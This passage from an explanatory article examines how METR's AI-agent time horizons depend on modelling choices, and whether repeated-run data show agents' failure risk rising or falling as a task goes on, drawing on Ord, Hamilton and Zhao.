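The researchers suspect that longer videos don't require more steps, because the questions stay about the same length. To check whether irrelevant footage was hiding an effect, they ran GPT-4o mini on 3,000 questions from CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a viewer needs to see to answer. More relevant footage made the questions little or no harder. Each doubling lowered success by an estimated 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from a 2.1-point fall to a 0.3-point rise.

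On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, success fell steeply on problems that take humans longer. METR suspects that the hard problems are "harder than easy questions in ways other than simply being longer". A steep curve can therefore come from differences in difficulty, and the curve can stay almost flat even when the material gets much longer.

### How much the analysis moves the figure

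In March 2026, METR published a research note on how far its horizons depend on modelling choices. It estimated these effects on the 50% horizons of recent models:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Other reasonable curve shapes | Up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 10% for others |
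| Errors in human times | Perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Capping human times at eight hours | 10% to 15% lower |

Failures on very short tasks can raise an agent's 50% horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A logistic curve predicts almost no failures on very easy tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted slope shallower. A shallower curve takes longer to drop to 50%, and the suite had no tasks above 30 hours to constrain it. Without those failures the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled. The slope therefore doesn't measure how quickly an agent deteriorates, because mistakes on tasks of a few seconds can change it.

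Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts are within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses are within a factor of 4. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's guess. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates on average, because an extreme value is more likely to include a large upward error. This inflates the horizons of the strongest models. METR estimated the effect by adding artificial errors to the times and extrapolating back to a suite with no errors. This lowered the Opus 4.6 horizon to 7 hours 38 minutes, but METR regards the result as very uncertain.

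Another correction works in the opposite direction. METR averages the times of successful human attempts only, but in its largest original group of tasks, people succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or slow, horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

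In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new estimates generally fell within the earlier intervals.

### Reading a 12-hour horizon

Here is how various readings of the Opus 4.6 figure compare with what METR measured:

| Reading | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Its predicted success rate is 50% on METR-style tasks that take a skilled newcomer about 12 hours | Correct, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours |
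| It can work alone for 12 hours | Wrong, because the hours are human time |
| It has an even chance on every 12-hour task | Wrong, because some tasks are nearly certain successes and others nearly certain failures |
| It can do half of the 12-hour jobs in an office | Unsupported, because the tasks are mostly software work with clear, automatic scoring, and experienced staff know their own projects |
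| It would fail half the time on 720 easy one-minute jobs in a row | Unsupported, because METR doesn't count that as a 12-hour task |
| Its context has decayed by the time it reaches the 12-hour mark | Unsupported, because the curve has no measure of context |
| Its long context does no harm | Also unsupported, for the same reason |

METR scores complete runs, so the 12-hour figure already includes any harm the agent's growing history did to its work. That harm could be large or zero, and the curve would not show which.

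A rising horizon doesn't show that models have become better at using long contexts. Kwa and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to greater reliability, better recovery from mistakes, and stronger reasoning and tool use. METR also chooses the software that runs each model, and software that clears old tool results at the right moments might raise a horizon without any change to the model.

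## Whether failure risk falls as a task goes on

A time-horizon curve alone can't show whether an agent's hazard rises, falls or stays constant during a task. The curve slopes downwards like a survival curve, and several researchers have read it as one, concluding first that the hazard was roughly constant and later that it falls. The curve's shape would support such conclusions if a two-hour task were a one-hour task that continued for another hour.

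### A half-life in human minutes

The simplest assumption is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data. If h is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t ÷ h).

An agent with a one-hour horizon then succeeds on 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 12.5% of three-hour tasks. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. Ord's explanation, given earlier, is that errors compound across subtasks. The way the task is divided doesn't change the total risk, since six ten-minute parts together carry the same risk as one hour-long part.

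If the risk of failure stays constant throughout a task, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length h × ln(p) ÷ ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is then about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, compared with METR's estimate of 15. Ord drew curves from this formula over METR's results for six agents and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's own curves, which have an extra parameter, but did not test this formally.

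The constant-hazard model fitted people less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so the model predicts a 6% success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes. The human curve could also fall more slowly because it averages over people of different ability, even if each person has a constant hazard. In a footnote, Ord added that agents' curves could have a similar problem if some tasks are easier per minute than others.

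### Weibull fits and a change of mind

To let the hazard change over time, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool in survival analysis:

S(t) = exp(−(t ÷ λ)^κ).

The scale λ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape κ sets how the hazard changes. If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's. Each time t doubles, the hazard falls by about 24% if κ is 0.6 and doubles if κ is 2.

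Hamilton found shape parameters below 1 for every model and for people, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Hamilton took this to mean that models don't deteriorate during a task and that "in fact they get better over time", but warned that human time and difficulty are almost the same thing in these data, and that the estimates for weak models were unreliable.

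In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted the result and dropped the assumption of a constant hazard because every model had a shape parameter significantly below 1. The shape parameters clustered around 0.6 and had hardly changed over the years, while λ had grown, so newer models seemed to have a lower hazard at every point in a task.

The agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they attempted much the same tasks. Anything about those tasks that flattens one model's curve will flatten the others' too.

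The choice of curve matters most for tasks where agents almost always succeed. Here are three curves for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour. The Weibull curve and METR's log-logistic curve have the same slope at one hour.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 0.4% |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.83 | 11 minutes | 14 seconds | 15% |
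| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 9% |

The last two curves differ by two minutes at 80% reliability, but at 99% one horizon is more than four times the other. The gap is larger for the curves fitted to METR's data. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon there is a twentieth of the log-logistic one. Hamilton gives gaps of 10 and 100 times at two very high success rates but labels both "99.9%", so one label must be a mistake.

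The data don't favour either curve. The Weibull fitted better for seven of Hamilton's language models and the logistic for the other seven. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also found that the two predicted results about equally well on tasks left out of the fit. Hamilton estimates that telling them apart at failure rates near 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks, whereas METR has 228.

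*On economics of A(S)I agents* already adopts the new reading, taking a shape below 1 to mean that agents which survive the early part of a task become less and less likely to fail. If true, this would be an argument against replacing an agent halfway through a task, because the new one would start in its riskiest period.

### The same curve with constant hazards

Zhao objects that frailty can flatten a success curve, just as it can make the average hazard in run logs fall. Suppose an agent completes 90% of runs on half of the one-hour tasks and 10% on the other half, for an average of 50%. If each task has a constant hazard, and two-hour tasks have the same mixture of hazards, the agent completes 81% of runs on the easier two-hour tasks and 1% on the harder ones, for an average of 41%. If all tasks shared a single constant hazard, the two-hour average would be 25%. Someone who saw only the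 averages would conclude that the second hour was much safer than the first.

Zhao works out how much frailty can explain. The first of two main propositions is that if β, the slope of METR's curve, is between 0 and 1, some mixture of constant hazards produces exactly that curve:

S(t) = average of e^(−rt) over tasks,

where r is a task's constant hazard and varies from task to task. The same is true of a Weibull curve with κ no greater than 1. All of Hamilton's curves are therefore compatible with agents whose hazard never changes during a task.

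The second proposition allows the hazard within each task to change too. It gives task i the success probability

pᵢ = exp(−Zᵢ × (t ÷ s)^k),

where Zᵢ is the task's frailty, s is a time scale and k is the within-task shape. The hazard falls during a task if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Zhao proves that some spread of frailties turns this model into METR's curve with slope β if, and only if,

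k ≥ β.

Mixing easy and hard tasks can only make the average curve flatter than the curves for individual tasks. For Weibull curves, this means that the shape fitted to the average, κ, is a lower limit on the within-task shape, k (k ≥ κ). A fitted κ of 0.6 could come from a k of 0.6, 1 or 3. When Zhao simulated tasks that varied widely in difficulty but all had constant hazards, the Weibull fit gave a shape of 0.53, which by Ord's reading would be a steep decline in failure risk.

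The published 80% and 50% horizons are enough to check which explanations remain possible. On METR's curve, the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so β is at most 1 exactly when that ratio is at most 1/4.

| 80% horizon ÷ 50% horizon | Slope | Within-task hazards that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/4 | Below 1 | Falling, constant or rising |
| Exactly 1/4 | 1 | Constant or rising |
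| Above 1/4 | Above 1 | Rising only |

For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's estimates were about 70 minutes and 12 hours, a ratio of about a tenth, so all three explanations fit. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratio was almost exactly a quarter.

The last row depends on METR's curve having the right shape. If every task had the same constant hazard, the true curve would be exponential, not log-logistic, and the ratio would be Ord's 0.32. That is above a quarter, so the check would wrongly indicate a rising hazard. Mixing different constant hazards can only lower the ratio, so ruling out constant hazards without assuming a curve shape requires a ratio above 0.32.

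Other analyses suggest that tasks of the same length do vary a great deal in difficulty. Moss, in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have an 80% chance of completing a 21-minute task of average difficulty. But for the model to average 80% on randomly chosen tasks of one length, those tasks would have to take people only 0.8 minutes, because the hard ones lower the average. Moss treats the human times as exact, so errors in them count as differences in difficulty. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model that treated estimated times separately had given 80% horizons about twice METR's own. The spread in difficulty is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

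### What a second run reveals

If tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty, two runs of one task should usually end the same way. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. If success depended only on the agent and the task's length, about 60% of the sets would have done so.

Zhao uses this agreement to estimate the within-task shape. A task's accumulated hazard is the hazard added up from start to finish, or Zᵢ × (t ÷ s)^k in the model above. Two independent runs both succeed with probability pᵢ², and squaring pᵢ doubles the accumulated hazard. The chance that two runs both succeed is therefore the same as the chance that one run succeeds on tasks long enough to carry twice the hazard:

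P(both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

Doubling a task's cumulative hazard requires doubling its length if the hazard rate is constant, but a smaller increase is enough if the rate rises during the task.

Take an agent whose success curve has a slope of 0.8, and tasks exactly at its 50% horizon. A single run succeeds half the time whatever the within-task shape is, but the results for two runs differ:

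| Within-task shape k | Increase in length that doubles the accumulated hazard | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (falling hazard) | 2.38 times | 33.3% |
| 1 (constant hazard) | 2 times | 36.5% |
| 2 (rising hazard) | 1.41 times | 43.1% |

The percentages come from 1 ÷ (1 + 2^(0.8/k)). Agreement is highest for the steepest shape because a steep curve within each task can produce a gentle average curve only if the tasks are very unequal. In the extreme case, where the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs would succeed on 50% of tasks.

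With real data the procedure is:

1. Fit METR's curve to the share of runs that succeed on each task.
2. For each task, calculate the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If y of n runs succeeded, this is y(y − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1)), so six successes in eight runs give 30 ÷ 56, or 54%.
3. Fit a second curve to these shares, with the same slope as the first.
4. Measure the horizontal distance between the curves in doublings of task length. This distance is 1/k.

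A distance below one doubling points to a rising hazard, and Zhao shows that this holds even if the hazard doesn't follow the Weibull form. If the average hazard per minute stays constant or falls as a task goes on, the true distance is at least one doubling. A distance below one therefore rules out a constant or falling average hazard, though the hazard could still fall during part of the task.

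The same reasoning applies to larger groups of runs. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, who found that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. If the hazard were constant in every task, that length would be four times shorter. In Zhao's model, the figures imply a k of about 1.6. Merlet Echavarría used the figures to measure reliability and drew no conclusion about the hazard within tasks.

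### The opening of a long task

The step from the distance between the curves to a within-task hazard rests on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Runs of one task are independent | Runs launched together may share a fault, which makes the hazard look as if it rises |
| Reruns and exclusions don't depend on difficulty or results | A constant hazard can look like a falling one. In two of Zhao's examples, the distance came out at 1.14 and 1.73 instead of 1 |
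| Tasks of every length have the same spread of frailties | The estimate can be wrong in either direction |
| The success curve is log-logistic | The distance can be wrong, with no general limit on the error |
| The human times are accurate | Random errors usually make a rising hazard harder to detect |
| The opening of a long task is as hard as a short task | The estimate doesn't describe the hazard within a task |

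The last one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption, is the most important. Survival analysis of patients can follow the same person from the first year into the second, but METR uses different tasks for different lengths, so nobody observes the same task at two lengths. There is no reason to think that the first few seconds of the eight-hour graphics-processor job resemble the three-second question about shell scripts.

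Suppose an agent completes 80% of one-hour tasks and 60% of two-hour tasks. Under the prefix assumption, 20% of runs fail in the first hour and 25% of the remaining runs fail in the second, so the hazard rises. But two-hour tasks may be harder from the start. If 22.5% of the remaining runs fail in each hour of a two-hour task, 60% still finish, so the same completion rates could also come from a hazard that is constant within each kind of task.

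Zhao proves that this is a general problem. If lengthening each task lowers its success rate, final results can't show whether the prefix assumption holds, no matter how many runs there are or how they are analyzed. They can show that the assumption is false only in special cases, such as when a longer group of tasks has a higher success rate. This can also happen when the average success rates are equal. For example, if the agent always solves half of the short tasks and never solves the other half, but solves every long task half the time, lengthening must have made some tasks easier, and repeated runs would reveal this.

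A violation can also closely mimic a rising hazard. If frailty is proportional to a task's total length, the estimated k is 2 even when the hazard is constant within every task. More generally, if frailty is proportional to length to the power a, the estimate is the true k plus a.

In Zhao's experiments on chains of arithmetic, models got the same first steps right less often when the task continued beyond them, so the prefix assumption can fail in this direction. In one of those experiments, an analysis of final results alone estimated the shape at 7.45 (interval 5.85 to 9.4), while the same method applied to the timing of errors within runs gave 4.20 (4.0 to 4.45). The first figure may also be too high because the method was biased upwards in some of Zhao's tests on artificial data. But when Zhao simulated 240 datasets in which the prefix assumption held, the interval from final results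 lay entirely above the interval from error timing only once.

A benchmark could test the assumption without running any task at two lengths. It would need randomly assigned short and long tasks with comparable openings, and a record of whether each run was still correct at a fixed checkpoint. If a smaller share of the long-task runs are still correct at the checkpoint, the assumption is false. Zhao tried this by randomly splitting the data from two experiments so that each arithmetic problem appeared at only one length. The test detected the violation in all 200 splits of one experiment and in 76% of those of the other.

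### METR's runs, reanalysed

Zhao applied the repeated-run method to METR's two public datasets, which have 170 and 228 tasks. They share 155 tasks and some of the same runs, so their results don't independently confirm each other. The analysis includes only models with at least 60 tasks run more than once, which left 32 models in the older dataset and 20 in the newer one. Zhao calls a model "frontier" if its 50% horizon was at least 100 minutes.

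Zhao estimates 1/k, and the table below inverts those estimates to give k. If the assumptions hold, a value above 1 means the hazard rises as a task goes on. Because runs launched together may share faults, Zhao repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from batches started at different times.

| Dataset and model | k from all pairs of runs (95% interval) | k from different batches only (95% interval) |
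|---|---|---|
| Older, o3 | 2.55 (1.41 to 5.43) | 2.58 (1.31 to 5.81) |
| Older, GPT-5 | 3.70 (2.09 to 8.55) | 3.29 (1.87 to 8.06) |
| Older, Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.25 (1.25 to 4.88) | 2.31 (1.27 to 6.17) |
| Newer, Claude 4 Opus | 1.35 (0.93 to 1.95) | 1.49 (0.84 to 2.72) |
| Newer, GPT-5 | 2.16 (1.31 to 3.77) | 2.24 (1.22 to 4.42) |
| Newer, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.88 (1.08 to 3.42) | 1.75 (0.95 to 3.64) |

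In more than 600 combinations of model and analysis, no interval lay entirely below 1, so the method found no evidence of a falling hazard. Many intervals included values below 1, however, so the results didn't rule one out. For frontier models, the estimates suggest a rising hazard. In the older dataset, all five frontier models had intervals entirely above 1 with either set of pairs. In the newer dataset, nine of ten did when Zhao used all pairs. The comparison between batches was possible for five of those models, and three had intervals entirely above 1.

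The evidence for a rising hazard weakens when the tasks are split by the source of their human times. With only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions, three of the five frontier models in the older dataset still had intervals above 1, but none of the ten in the newer one did. Using fewer tasks widens the intervals, but the estimates also fell. Across all eligible models in the newer dataset, the typical k was about 1.5 with every task, 1.3 with tasks that people had completed, and 1.0 with tasks whose times were expert guesses. Both subsets gave lower values than the full set, which suggests that combining the two kinds of task creates part of the apparent rise. The comparison is rough because only 13 of the 20 models had enough tasks with guessed times.

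Errors in the human times may make the rise look smaller than it is. When Zhao applied a correction like the one METR had used, the typical frontier k increased from 1.9 to 2.3 in the newer dataset and from 2.6 to 2.9 in the older one. This correction assumes that recorded times scatter randomly around the true ones. If the true times scatter around the recorded ones instead, as they might when an expert assigns the same round figure to several tasks, the correction raises k too much.

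Shared faults could also explain the frontier results. In the newer dataset, a between-run correlation of 0.26 to 0.65, depending on the model, would make a constant hazard look like the one Zhao found. Runs from the same batch in that dataset showed no extra agreement (−0.11, interval −0.35 to 0.07). In the older dataset, the interval is −0.43 to 0.82, so the test provides little evidence either way. Neither test would detect a fault that affected every batch.

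In the older dataset, the ordinary success curves for o3 and GPT-5 had slopes slightly above 1, which would imply a rising hazard even without data from repeated runs. But the ratios of their 80% to 50% horizons were 0.27 and 0.29, below 0.32, so a curve with a different shape could still be consistent with constant hazards. In the newer dataset, the two models' slopes were about 0.9 and 0.8.

Zhao reports a similar result from an anonymous paper submitted to the ICLR 2027 conference, *The declining hazard reported for AI agents is a pooling artefact*. That paper uses METR's repeated runs to estimate the spread of task difficulty without assuming a particular form, and its corrected shapes are above 1. The two projects reached this conclusion independently but from the same data. The anonymous paper also assumes that difficulty doesn't change with length, and it acknowledges that this kind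 of data can't test that assumption.

Together, the two analyses give good reason to reject the claim that METR's curves show agents becoming less likely to fail as a task goes on. The case that failure risk rises is weaker, because it depends on the prefix assumption, which is doubtful for METR's tasks, and on whose estimates of human completion time go into the data.

### A known hazard and an unknown cause

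Researchers could know exactly how the hazard changes during a task and still not know whether context is responsible, because these studies measure the hazard per minute of human work, and runs at the same point on that scale can have very different contexts.

The risk of failure per step could rise because later stages are harder, because the agent has already damaged files, or because the transcript is growing. The risk could also fall even while the growing transcript makes failure more likely. Suppose an agent starts with a 4% chance of failing at each step because it doesn't know the code, and this falls to 1% as it learns. If the growing transcript adds a risk that climbs from zero to 2%, the total still falls from 4% to 3%, although the transcript accounts for most of the risk by the end.

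In Zhao's arithmetic task, researchers can time every error and each step is the same kind of operation, yet the cause is still hard to identify. Qwen3-8B made fewer errors on the second half of a long chain when it received that half as a separate task. But the separate task had shorter lists of numbers to search, and its context no longer included the model's reasoning about the first half. Either change could have produced the improvement. Separating them would require keeping the full lists, removing only the old reasoning, and comparing the model's success on the same remaining steps.
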